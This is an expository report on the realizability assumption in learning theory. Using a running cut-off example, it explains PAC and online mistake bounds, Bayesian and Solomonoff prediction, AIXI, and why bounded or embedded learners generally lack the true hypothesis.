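# The realizability assumption in learning theory, and why bounded learners cannot rely on it

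## What realizability means

Learning theory studies what a learner can infer from data, and how much data and computation the inference takes. In most of its results, the learner starts with a set of candidate rules or probability models, called its hypothesis class, and uses the data to choose among them. Realizability is the assumption that the truth is one of the candidates. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (2023) describes it as the belief that the law of nature lies in a set of hypotheses known in advance. The paper adds that the assumption fits the history of science badly, since scientific theories usually turn out to be not quite correct.

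When the assumption fails, every hypothesis in the class is false. Statisticians call this misspecification, and learning theorists call the setting unrealizable or agnostic. This failure is hard to rule out for a bounded learner, which has finite memory and computing time, as every physical learner does, and so can represent and evaluate only some hypotheses.

### The parts of a learning problem

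In a simple example, a learner receives inputs, which are numbers drawn evenly from the range 0 to 100, and must give each one a label of 1 or 0. The true rule, called the target, assigns 1 to numbers in the interval from 20 up to 70 and 0 to all others. The learner does not know the target, and it considers only rules that assign 1 to every number below a single cut-off and 0 to the rest. Each such rule is a hypothesis, and the hypothesis class contains one for every possible cut-off.

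Both kinds of rule are common examples, and *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), a standard textbook, uses each to show how an infinite class can still be learnable. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) distinguishes two sets that are easy to confuse: the concept class, which contains the true rule, and the hypothesis space, which the learner searches. Here the concept class is the set of intervals and the hypothesis space is the set of cut-offs.

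A loss is a penalty for a prediction. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. A hypothesis's average loss over fresh inputs is its risk, or error. A cut-off at 50 is wrong on the numbers below 20 and on those from 50 to 70, so its error is 40%. Moving the cut-off to 70 removes the second group of mistakes and lowers the error to 20%. No cut-off does better, because getting the numbers below 20 right would require a cut-off at or near 0, which would mislabel every number from 20 to 70.

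Regret compares the learner with the best fixed hypothesis in its class. Suppose the learner labels 100 numbers one after another and gets 26 wrong, while the cut-off at 70, the best in hindsight, gets 20 wrong. The learner's regret is then 6. A learner can have low regret and still have a high loss. If it had used the cut-off at 70 from the start, it would have had no regret but would still have mislabeled 20 numbers.

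A Bayesian learner does not pick one hypothesis. It starts with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis before any data, and turns it into a posterior, the probability after the data, by Bayes' law:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / P(e)

where h is a hypothesis and e the evidence. For this the hypotheses must assign probabilities to labels. So suppose that a clerk copies the labels and flips each one with probability 0.1, and that the learner knows about the clerk. Its hypotheses are now "soft" cut-offs, which give probability 0.9 to the label on the expected side and 0.1 to the other. Let the learner consider only the soft cut-offs at 50 and 70, with a prior of one half each. It sees the number 60 with label 1. The cut-off at 70 gave that label probability 0.9 and the cut-off at 50 gave it 0.1, so the posterior for 70 rises to 0.9.

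It remains to measure how far a probabilistic hypothesis is from the true source. The usual measure is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a prediction gave to what then happened, and the KL divergence is the expected extra log loss per observation from predicting with a distribution Q when the data come from P:

D(P, Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

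with the sum running over the possible labels y. The soft cut-off at 70 agrees with the clerk's copy of the interval on every number from 20 up, and there the divergence is zero. On the numbers below 20 the two have their probabilities the wrong way round, 0.9 against 0.1, and the sum comes to about 1.76 in natural logarithms. Those numbers are a fifth of the range, so the average divergence is about 0.35. For the soft cut-off at 50 it is about 0.70.

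### Some hypothesis makes no errors

The textbook definition belongs to probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner receives a batch of labelled examples, with each input drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and must output a hypothesis. A class is PAC learnable if, for any error tolerance ε and any failure probability δ, some finite number of examples is enough for the learner to output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis whose error is at most ε. The guarantee is approximate because a finite sample misses some details of the world, and probabilistic because the draw may be unlucky, such as when a sample contains the same input over and over.

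That promise holds for every input distribution and target that satisfy realizability. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David define realizability as the assumption that some hypothesis h* in the class has zero error. Diochnos states the learner's goal a little differently, as coming within ε of the lowest risk in the class. Under realizability that lowest risk is zero, so the two goals are the same.

The definition requires zero error only under the distribution that produces the inputs, so the target itself need not be in the class. If the numbers came only from the range 20 to 100, the cut-off at 70 would never be wrong, and realizability would hold even though the target is an interval, but it would fail once numbers below 20 appeared. Realizability therefore depends on the class, the target and the inputs, and a learner can lose it when only the inputs change.

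### Some hypothesis fits the whole sequence

In each round of online learning, the learner receives an input, predicts its label and then sees the true one. Learning theorists usually make no statistical assumptions about the inputs, and an adversary who knows the learner's method may choose them, so realizability is a condition on the sequence of examples. *Online Classification with Predictions* (2024) defines the setting as realizable if some hypothesis in the class is guaranteed to have labelled every example the learner observes. Since that hypothesis makes no mistakes, the learner's regret equals the number of mistakes the learner makes.

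Suppose the cut-off learner sees 40 with label 1, 90 with label 0, 65 with label 1 and 80 with label 0. Every cut-off above 65 and up to 80 fits all four, and these surviving hypotheses form the version space. If 10 then arrives with label 0, the version space becomes empty, because any cut-off that gives 40 the label 1 must give 10 the same label. The learner now has proof that the sequence is not realizable by its class. This proof depends on the labels being exact, since if they had passed through the clerk, the label on 10 might be one of his slips.

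### The prior gives the truth some weight

For a Bayesian learner, realizability means that the true source of the observations has positive prior probability. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses this definition. This probability can be tiny but not zero, because Bayes' law multiplies the prior by a factor that depends on the evidence, and zero times any finite factor is still zero. Game theorists call the same property a "grain of truth", and it is harder to secure when the environment contains other players.

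This form is too strict when the hypotheses vary continuously. Suppose that the truth is a soft cut-off at 70 and that the learner spreads its prior evenly over all soft cut-offs from 0 to 100. Then every exact value, including 70, has prior probability zero. Nothing is wrong with this learner, though, because it puts plenty of weight on cut-offs very near 70. Statisticians use a weaker condition, that the prior puts positive weight on every KL neighbourhood of the truth. A KL neighbourhood is the set of hypotheses whose KL divergence from the truth is below some δ above zero. In the example, a soft cut-off one unit away from 70 disagrees with the truth on 1% of the numbers and has a divergence of about 0.018. The cut-offs within one unit on either side of 70 hold 2% of the prior. A smaller δ gives a narrower band with less weight, but the weight is always positive.

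The KL condition comes from a theorem that Lorraine Schwartz published in 1965. As stated in Kleijn (2016), *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, the theorem assumes that the data are independent draws from a true distribution inside the model, that the prior meets the KL condition, and that statistical tests can distinguish the truth from everything outside a given neighbourhood of it with vanishing error. The posterior weight on that neighbourhood then tends to 1. Joseph Doob's 1949 theorem does not need the KL condition, but it allows the posterior to fail to concentrate around the truth for a set of truths with prior probability zero. Under the even prior, any single cut-off has probability zero, so Doob's theorem alone does not guarantee convergence for a cut-off of 70. Kleijn notes that these exceptional sets can become very large in models that a finite list of parameters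 cannot describe.

Schwartz's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Kleijn's counterexample is a distribution on an interval whose width is known but whose location is not. The KL divergence between any two different locations is infinite, so no prior can meet the condition, yet the posterior still converges to the true location. Cut-offs behave the same way when the labels are exact. If the true cut-off is 70, a hard cut-off at 69 gives probability zero to the label that 69.5 actually has, so the divergence is infinite. The cut-offs consistent with the labels still narrow towards 70.

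### Assumptions that realizability is confused with

Realizability is easy to confuse with the other conditions that learning results often list beside it. The most common of these is that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), which means that each example is a fresh draw from the same distribution. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David state this assumption separately, and neither assumption implies the other. The evenly drawn numbers in the running example are i.i.d., but no cut-off fits them. If an adversary picks every number to confuse the learner and a cut-off at 70 supplies the labels, the sequence is realizable but far from i.i.d. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies such a case. An adversary chooses the inputs, the learner may decline to answer, and the paper calls the setting "realizable" because the target is in the class.

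Noise causes more trouble, because sources differ on whether a realizable problem can include it. In *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), realizable means that a function in the class determines the label with probability 1, so any randomness in the labels makes the problem agnostic. The PAC definition has the same consequence. In Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's main example, a learner predicts from colour and softness whether a papaya is tasty. They point out that two papayas of the same colour and softness may taste different, in which case no rule based on those two features has zero error. Li and colleagues' usage allows noisy observations. One of their learners must estimate the probability that a biased coin lands heads, and it sees only individual flips. The flips are random, but the problem is realizable because each hypothesis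 is a probability and the true probability is among them. Diochnos uses a third approach and assumes realizability for the clean labels, before any corruption.

The difference is mostly in what counts as a hypothesis. If hypotheses are rules that output labels, noise rules out zero error even when the correct rule is in the class. If they are probability models, they describe the noise too, and realizability means that one of them is correct. The probabilistic reading is more useful for a Bayesian, and the rest of this report uses it wherever the data source is random. On that reading, a problem can be noisy and still realizable, as with a soft cut-off observed through the clerk. A problem can also be unrealizable without any noise, as with the original interval, which has exact labels that no cut-off matches.

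A large sample does not make up for a missing hypothesis either. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David split the error of a learner that picks the best-fitting hypothesis into two parts. The approximation error is the lowest error that any hypothesis in the class achieves, and it does not depend on the sample size. The estimation error is the rest, which arises because the learner sees only a sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows. For the cut-off learner facing the interval, the approximation error is 20% whether it sees ten examples or ten million. Realizability makes the approximation error zero but does not remove the estimation error. Suppose the target is a cut-off at 70 and the learner has seen only 30 with label 1 and 90 with label 0. A cut-off at 35 fits both examples, so the learner may choose it and be wrong on 35% of the numbers, even though its class contains the target.

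The failure can also go unnoticed in a small sample. If the learner draws five numbers while the interval is the target, there is about a one-in-three chance (0.8 to the fifth power) that none of them falls below 20, and then some cut-off fits all five labels. A good fit to the data so far is therefore weak evidence of realizability, particularly when the data are few. The learner could restore realizability by switching to the class of intervals, which contains the target and also every cut-off, since a cut-off is an interval that starts at 0. But the learner would then have a larger class to search, and if it has only considered cut-offs, it may not know which larger class to try.

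### Two senses of "ambiguity"

In this report, an "ambiguous input" is one whose label the data so far do not settle. Learning theorists use "ambiguity" in this sense, while economists use it for something else. MIRI's 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* gives the example of a classifier that has to recognise cats but has trained only on pictures of house cats and dogs. Those pictures do not settle whether a wild cat is a cat, so several models that fit them equally well may disagree. After the labels for 40, 90, 65 and 80 above, the number 72 is ambiguous for the cut-off learner because some surviving cut-offs lie below it and some above. The number 10 is not ambiguous because all the surviving cut-offs give it label 1, although that label is wrong under the interval.

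In economics, the word applies to the probabilities themselves, a use that goes back to Daniel Ellsberg. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described situations in which many reasonable people violate Leonard Savage's axioms of rational choice, and in which no meaningful probabilities can be inferred from their choices. Someone who has no idea how often the clerk flips labels, and who will not settle on one probability for the next flip, is in such a situation. One way to represent this state of belief is with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Below, "credal set" means such a set, and "ambiguous" describes only inputs.

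## What the assumption buys, and why it is usually made

When labels are exact and the class contains the true hypothesis, the learner can discard every hypothesis that gets even one label wrong and be sure that at least one will remain. Several well-known guarantees rely on this fact or on its Bayesian counterpart, that the true hypothesis always keeps some weight. Each proof uses realizability at a particular step, and much of the remaining argument holds without it.

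### Elimination from a random sample

Suppose that the class is finite, with |H| hypotheses, and that the learner receives m independent examples and outputs any hypothesis that fits all of them. It goes wrong only if some hypothesis with an error above ε survives every example. Such a hypothesis labels a random input correctly with probability below 1 − ε, so it survives with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The class has at most |H| of these bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them survives is at most |H| · e^(−εm). That is no more than δ when

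m ≥ (1/ε) · ln(|H|/δ)

MIT's *Learnability and VC Dimension* gives this bound for any distribution under which realizability holds. The assumption ensures that the learner will find a hypothesis that fits every example, but it does not affect the probability that a bad hypothesis fits them all. So even without realizability, a learner that finds a perfect fit to enough examples can rely on that hypothesis under the same input distribution, whatever the target is, though it has no assurance of finding one.

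With 2^20 hypotheses, which is about a million, and with ε and δ both at 0.01, the bound asks for about 1,850 examples.

If every hypothesis makes some mistakes, the learner has to compare error rates instead. It can safely pick the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on the sample if the sample estimates every hypothesis's error to within ε/2, because its choice is then within ε of the best. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, any one estimate misses by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−mε²/2). Adding this up over the class gives

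m ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2|H|/δ)

or about 383,000 examples for the same class, more than 200 times as many. Lecture notes from UBC, the University of British Columbia, have |H| + 1 in place of 2|H|, which lowers the figure to about 369,000. The larger sample also comes with a weaker promise, since the learner ends up within ε of the best hypothesis in the class, and that hypothesis may itself be poor.

Most of the gap comes from the change from 1/ε to 1/ε². To rule out a hypothesis that errs on 1% of inputs when another never errs, the learner needs to see only one mistake. After about 460 examples, the chance that none has appeared falls to 1%. If two hypotheses instead err on 20% and 21% of inputs, and never on the same ones, the difference between their mistake counts varies by chance, and the learner needs about 16,400 examples before the expected difference is even twice its standard deviation.

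### Mistakes on a sequence

In online learning, the same idea works without any assumption about how the inputs arise. *Algorithms and Improved bounds for online learning under finite hypothesis class* (Sharma and Murthy, 2019) describes two learners that track the version space. One predicts with any surviving hypothesis. Each mistake eliminates at least that hypothesis, so the learner can make as many as |H| − 1 mistakes, over a million in the example. The other, the halving algorithm, predicts by majority vote among the surviving hypotheses, so each mistake eliminates at least half of them.

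After M mistakes, then, the version space V holds at most |H|/2^M hypotheses. Realizability supplies the other half of the argument, because the true hypothesis always survives and V never becomes empty:

1 ≤ |V| ≤ |H| / 2^M, and therefore M ≤ log₂|H|

For 2^20 hypotheses, that is at most 20 mistakes, however long the sequence. Without realizability, the left-hand side is 0 and the inequality puts no limit on M. If the clerk from the earlier example flips a single label, the learner permanently discards the true hypothesis, and later labels may eliminate all the others. Hedge, an algorithm from agnostic learning, avoids this by lowering a hypothesis's weight after a mistake instead of removing it.

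For an infinite class, log₂|H| is infinite, so the bound gives no finite limit. Nick Littlestone found the quantity that replaces it, now called the Littlestone dimension. *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) defines it using mistake trees. A mistake tree has an input at every branching point, with one branch for label 0 and one for label 1. The class shatters the tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some hypothesis in the class gives the inputs on that path the labels of the branches taken. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree that the class shatters.

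An adversary can force that many mistakes by walking down the tree and declaring every prediction wrong. The sequence stays realizable because some hypothesis fits whichever path results. Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm makes no more mistakes than this. For each of the two labels, it computes the dimension of the set of hypotheses that would remain if that label were correct, and it predicts the label with the larger dimension. Every mistake then lowers the dimension of the version space by at least one, and the dimension cannot fall below zero while any hypothesis remains. Littlestone proved in 1988 that the dimension equals the best mistake bound for deterministic learners, and *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) gives a matching result for randomised learners.

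Realizability does not by itself make the Littlestone dimension finite. If the cut-off can be any real number from 0 to 100, an adversary can ask about 50, reject the learner's answer, and then ask about the midpoint of the remaining range. Some cut-off always fits the labels, so the learner can be wrong in every round and the dimension is infinite. Yet the same class is easy to learn from random examples. PAC learning depends on a different measure, the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For cut-offs it is 1, because no cut-off can label the smaller of two numbers 0 and the larger 1. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that the Littlestone dimension is never below the VC dimension.

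With only 2^20 evenly spaced cut-offs, the Littlestone dimension is 20, the same as the halving bound. In the unrealizable case, according to *Model Theory and Machine Learning* (2018), no learner, even a randomised one, can guarantee an expected regret below √(L · T/8) over T rounds, where L is the Littlestone dimension. Over a million rounds, that lower bound is about 1,580, compared with at most 20 mistakes in total when the true cut-off is in the class.

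### What a Bayesian mixture guarantees

A Bayesian with equal prior weights on a finite set of exact rules, who always predicts the more probable label, is running the halving algorithm. Hypotheses that assign probabilities need a different argument, because an unlikely observation only lowers their weight. Such a learner predicts with a mixture Q, the average of its hypotheses weighted by the prior w. For a whole sequence of observations x,

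Q(x) = Σ w(h) · h(x) ≥ w(h) · h(x)

since a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them. The probabilities that the learner gives to successive observations multiply to Q(x), so its total log loss is −ln Q(x). Taking negative logarithms of both sides gives

loss of Q ≤ loss of h + ln(1/w(h))

This bound holds for every hypothesis and every sequence, whatever produced it. With 2^20 equally weighted hypotheses, the learner's total log loss exceeds that of the best hypothesis by at most 13.9 nats. In the essay for MIRI, Demski and Garrabrant compare the hypotheses to experts and the posterior to the learner's trust in them, and conclude that Bayesian reasoning makes some sense even when every expert is wrong.

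As with low regret, this does not guarantee good predictions. Suppose the learner considers only soft cut-offs at 50 and 70, while the target is the interval from 20 up to 70, observed through the clerk. Its total loss is never more than ln 2, about 0.69, above that of the better cut-off. But the cut-off at 70 loses an average of 0.35 more per observation than the true source, so after 1,000 observations its total loss is about 350 higher, and so is the learner's.

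Realizability allows h in the bound to be the true source P. The learner's total expected extra loss relative to P, over the entire future, is then at most ln(1/w(P)). The expected extra loss in each round is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the total can be finite only if the extra loss per round shrinks to zero. The learner's next-step predictions therefore converge to the true probabilities. The argument fails when h is false, because the learner may predict better than h in some rounds and worse in others. These gains and losses can cancel indefinitely without the predictions converging, and the posterior may oscillate.

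A similar calculation limits the number of wrong guesses. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike's 2016 doctoral thesis, proves a bound for binary observations whose true probabilities stay at least some distance from one half. Suppose the learner gives equal weight to 2^20 soft cut-offs, one of which is true, and the clerk flips a tenth of the labels. By Leike's bound, the learner makes at most about 35 more mistakes in expectation than someone who knows the true cut-off, however many labels they both predict.

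### Merging of opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a stronger result in 1962 about a learner's beliefs over the whole future, including claims that no finite amount of data could verify. If every event with positive probability under the true source also has positive probability under the learner's mixture, then with probability 1 the learner's conditional probabilities approach the true ones for all future events at once. Game theorists and statisticians call this merging of opinions.

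Leike illustrates the benefit of the assumption with a world in which all ravens are black. At any point the learner has seen only finitely many birds, but if its prior gives the true source some weight, its confidence that all ravens are black tends to 1.

The Blackwell-Dubins condition is slightly weaker than a grain of truth. One of Leike's examples is a source that produces a 1 with probability 2/3 until the first 0 appears, and then behaves like a fair coin. A learner that always expects a fair coin has no grain of truth here, because a long enough opening run of 1s can make its probabilities too small by any factor. But the first 0 eventually arrives, and the learner is exactly right from then on. The condition cannot be weakened much further, because Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1994 that, under a mild side condition, only learners that meet it merge in this strong sense.

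### Solomonoff's prior

The obvious way to secure a grain of truth is to include as many hypotheses as possible. Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior in 1964 that covers every computable source. It uses a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program, and feeds it random bits as a program. The prior probability of a sequence x is the probability that the output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

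with the sum running over the programs p whose output begins with x. Short programs count for more, but no program that fits the data counts for nothing. A computable source P receives a weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of its shortest description. The log-loss bound therefore applies with K · ln 2 as the maximum extra loss, and the Blackwell-Dubins theorem applies too.

Leike calculates that this learner makes at most about 1.4 mistakes per bit of program when it predicts a computable sequence. If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, the learner makes at most about 1,400 mistakes, however long it runs. The bound depends on the choice of universal machine, which can add a large constant, and it doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. The probability that the learner assigns to the correct next symbol tends to 1 more slowly than any computable function. No computer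 can calculate M exactly, because that would require knowing which programs eventually produce a given output.

Solomonoff's mixture can also predict some sources outside its class. If a coin's chance of heads is an incomputable number, no computable hypothesis matches it exactly, and the mixture does not merge with the truth in the strong sense. But computable probabilities come arbitrarily close to that number, and Leike shows that the learner's short-term forecasts become accurate except in a fraction of rounds that tends to zero.

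### AIXI and the step from prediction to action

Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's theory to action in 2000 with AIXI, an idealised agent that holds a Solomonoff-style prior over computable environments and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI earns the maximum expected reward if the environment is drawn from that prior, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that this is almost the definition of AIXI. Ideally, AIXI would also be asymptotically optimal, meaning that it would learn to act about as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start. Laurent Orseau showed that it is not, even when the true environment is in its class. Hutter likewise concludes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that no universal agent can have a property of this kind in general.

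The agent's actions determine what data it sees. Leike's "dogmatic prior" puts most of its weight on environments in which any departure from a chosen policy leads to zero reward forever. The agent follows the policy as long as it expects a little reward from it, so it never learns that departing from the policy doesn't have this effect. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, and the chosen policy gets every third bit right. The agent will then earn a third of the available reward, when random guessing would earn it half. The agent learns the value of its own policy because it sees the results of following it, but realizability does not ensure that it learns the value of the actions it avoids.

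Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is also optimal in the sense that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike showed that every policy, however bad, is optimal in this sense among all computable environments, because for any policy some environment rewards it and punishes the alternatives. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), by Leike and Hutter, concludes that such results undermine all existing optimality claims for AIXI.

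Thompson sampling, a different way of choosing actions, does better. The agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment long enough to cover most of the future reward it cares about, and then draws again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best achievable value tends to zero in every environment in a countable class.

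Their proof uses realizability twice. It assumes that the class contains the true environment, and it relies on that environment's posterior weight not shrinking to zero. After enough data, all but a small share of the posterior weight lies on environments that nearly agree with the mixture about what the agent will see. The true environment keeps more weight than that share, so it must be among those that agree. A plan that works in the sampled environment therefore works almost as well in the true one. If the true environment had no weight, the sampled environments could agree with one another and all be wrong about the consequences of a plan.

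The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and it does not protect the agent from irreversible mistakes. An agent that has fallen into a trap where all actions are equally bad counts as optimal from then on. To show that regret grows more slowly than time, Leike and colleagues also assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes added exploration, such as Thompson sampling, as the remedy for AIXI's failure. So far, every useful guarantee about actions assumes realizability, but realizability is not sufficient on its own.

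### How good the reasons are

Faster learning is the most concrete reason to assume realizability, but a learner can often benefit without making the assumption. Both sample bounds above apply to a learner that picks the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes. If the truth is in the class, that learner needs only 1,850 examples, whether or not anyone assumed it was there. The assumption changes what a theorist can guarantee in advance. With halving, it also changes what the learner does, because the learner relies on it to discard hypotheses and may end up with none if it is false.

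The algorithms are also simple to write down, but this is a weak reason for a bounded learner to assume realizability, because they can be hard or impossible to run. Run directly, the halving algorithm polls every surviving hypothesis in every round, up to a million in the example. *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (2024) notes that certain structured classes allow an efficient version, and cut-offs are one. The surviving cut-offs form an unbroken range, so the learner can store the two ends and test the middle. Other classes may offer no such shortcut, and the best possible learner may not be computable at all. *On Computable Online Learning* (2023) describes a class with Littlestone dimension 1 for which any computable optimal learner would have to solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops.

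Realizability helps theorists study estimation error separately from approximation error. Lecture notes from the University of Delaware use it this way, treating finite classes first with the assumption and then without it. This is a reasonable first step in an analysis. But according to the same notes, a more restricted class protects against overfitting while increasing bias. A theorist who keeps the assumption cannot see this increase, because the assumption sets the approximation error to zero.

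One may still hope that a rich enough class will contain the truth or come close to it. Leike, whose thesis deliberately ignores limits on computation, calls the assumption "rather weak" when the class includes all computable environments. The hope is reasonable for prediction, as the incomputable coin shows, although the losses from a close but wrong hypothesis can still add up. A soft cut-off one unit from the true one loses only about 0.018 per observation, but that comes to 18 after 1,000 observations and keeps growing. No comparable result shows that coming close is enough for choosing actions. Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI has to be far larger than the world it learns about.

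Under the finite-class bound, enlarging the class from 2^20 hypotheses to 2^40 raises the number of examples needed from about 1,850 to about 3,230, which many learners could manage. But a learner that checks its hypotheses one by one would then have more than a trillion to check instead of about a million.

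## Why a bounded learner's hypotheses leave out the true one

In the 2017 write-up of her talk for MIRI, Jessica Taylor wrote that the actual universe won't be in a learner's hypothesis class because "your hypotheses need to fit in your head". Several arguments of varying strength support this claim. Memory limits how many hypotheses a learner can name, and computing time limits which of them it can use. A learner that is part of the world also has to model itself.

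### Counting hypotheses

A memory of b bits has 2^b possible states, so a learner that stores its current hypothesis there can represent at most 2^b hypotheses. There are 2^n inputs of n bits, and a yes/no rule may label each of them either way, so there are 2^(2^n) rules the learner might need. To be able to represent any of them, it needs 2^n bits, one for each input's label. For 20-bit inputs, that is 1,048,576 bits, or 128 kilobytes.

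One megabyte of memory, which any phone has, is just enough to specify any rule that gives each 23-bit input a yes-or-no label. Each further bit of input doubles the memory required. On 24-bit inputs, the number of possible rules is the square of the number that a megabyte can specify. A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels takes 784 bits, and a table with a label for every such picture would need about 10^236 bits.

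A better code does not remove the limit, because it can give some rules shorter names only by giving others longer names or none. The 2^20 evenly spaced cut-offs from the earlier example need only 20 bits each because the code leaves out every other rule. This small memory is enough if the true rule is one of those cut-offs.

By the counting argument, a bounded learner leaves out almost all rules on long inputs, but the true rule may not be one of them. Whether it is depends on how well the learner's code suits the world. According to Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, a basic lesson of machine learning is that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, which help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others.

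A Bayesian learner may run out of memory sooner, because it generally has to store a weight for every hypothesis rather than just the index of one.

### A source that runs the learner

Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable learner can include even all the rules that a computer could follow. He was criticising Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which aimed to calculate by formal rules how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. In Sterkenburg's reconstruction, Putnam required a universal method of prediction to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, but no method can meet both conditions.

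For any computable learner, the proof constructs a sequence of bits that the learner predicts poorly. Before each bit, the learner states a probability that the bit will be 1. The source of the sequence runs a copy of the learner's program on the bits so far, starting with none, and outputs whichever bit the learner considers less likely to come next, or 0 if there is a tie. It repeats this step forever. The source is computable because the learner is, yet the learner never gives the bit that comes next a probability above one half.

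Laplace's rule of succession is easy to defeat. After k ones among n bits, it gives the next bit a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1. Suppose a source always outputs the bit with the lower forecast probability, or 0 if the two are tied. The forecasts begin 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, so the source outputs 0, 1, 0, and it keeps alternating. This pattern is simple, but the learner never predicts it, because a Bayesian who uses Laplace's rule considers only coins with a fixed bias.

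If the learner is Bayesian, this failure proves that its class lacks the true hypothesis. The source is deterministic, so the true hypothesis gives every actual bit probability 1 and has no log loss. If the learner had given that hypothesis a prior weight of w, its total loss could never exceed ln(1/w), by the log-loss bound. But the learner loses at least ln 2 on every bit, so its total loss grows without limit, and w must be zero. Adding the missing hypothesis to the class does not solve the problem, because the result is a new learner that another source defeats.

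This diagonal argument does not apply to Solomonoff's mixture, because no computer can run the mixture exactly and so no computable source can use it in this way. A computer can approach the mixture's probabilities from below by running more and more programs, and Solomonoff and Leonid Levin built their theory around this property, which is weaker than computability. Sterkenburg argues that their approach still fails, because a more general diagonal argument applies to it.

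Settling for calibrated forecasts does not help either. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for other percentages. David Oakes showed in 1985 that no prior guarantees calibrated forecasts on every sequence. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, credits Philip Dawid with the same point about any statistical forecasting system. The source above makes the learner miscalibrated because it outputs 0 whenever the learner gives 1 a probability of at least one half, and outputs 1 otherwise.

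### What it costs to defeat a learner

The source can run the learner's program and output the opposite of each bit it predicts. Legg proves that the source's shortest program is longer than the learner's by at most a fixed number of bits, which encode the instructions for running the learner and reversing its prediction. Reversing a bit also takes little time and memory, so a similar result holds when complexity is measured by time and memory instead of program length. A world with slightly more computing power than the learner can therefore contain a source that the learner cannot predict. Another agent that predicts the learner could be such a source. Guessing at random doesn't solve the problem, because the source can estimate the probability of each guess and output the less likely bit.

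Legg uses this result to show how complex a good predictor must be. He counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. A predictor that can learn every sequence generated by a program of up to n bits must itself be about n bits long. If it were much shorter, a program of fewer than n bits could generate a sequence that it fails to learn. Predictors with this ability exist that are only slightly longer than n bits. But Legg also proves that, for any consistent formal system, there is a limit on n beyond which the system cannot prove that any particular predictor has this ability. He puts the limit at around 1,000 bits for reasonable systems.

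The requirement applies to learning all sequences up to a given complexity, but a single complex sequence can be easy to learn. For example, a predictor that always outputs 0 will learn any sequence that ends in an endless run of zeros, however complicated its beginning.

Legg also gives the predictor unlimited computing time, which makes many sequences easier to learn than they would be in practice. He describes one short predictor that learns every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, and predicts the next bit using the first program whose output matches the bits seen so far. The sequences that require a long predictor must therefore be extremely slow to compute, and a bounded learner is unlikely to encounter one. But to predict the 51st bit, the short predictor may need about 5 ×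 10^30 steps. Computing time therefore usually limits a bounded learner more than the length of its program does. If the learner can run for only a million steps per bit, a source that runs for slightly longer can generate a sequence that the learner fails to predict.

Like the counting argument, the diagonal argument shows only that some source is missing, and few natural processes run a learner's program and do the opposite of what it predicts. The diagonal argument is stronger in one respect, because the source that Putnam constructs is about as simple as the learner, whereas the rules that counting leaves out could all be very complicated. It also considers only computable sources, which favors the learner. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked in 1985 that, as far as he knew, nature is not subject to the limits of computability that statisticians face.

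### Modelling a world from inside it

Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), which includes their essay on world-models, compares two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game and can hold in his mind the whole game and every other game he might be playing. Emmy is part of her environment, so a fully detailed model of it would have to include a fully detailed model of her. That self-model would be as big as Emmy herself, leaving no room for the rest of the world. *Embedded Agency* concludes that she cannot store even one valid hypothesis about how the world works.

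Suppose a world consists of 100 bits, and 10 of them are Emmy's memory. The other 90 bits can be in 2^90 arrangements, but her memory has only 2^10, or 1,024, states. She can therefore give at most 1,024 of those arrangements a record of their own, whatever code she uses.

Critics have replied that Emmy does not need a record for every arrangement, only for the one she lives in, which may compress well. If the 90 bits alternate between 0 and 1, a very short description covers them all. But most arrangements have no such pattern. By the same kind of counting as before, fewer than one in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter than the arrangement itself. Whether a true description fits in Emmy's memory therefore depends on how regular her world is, not only on her being inside it.

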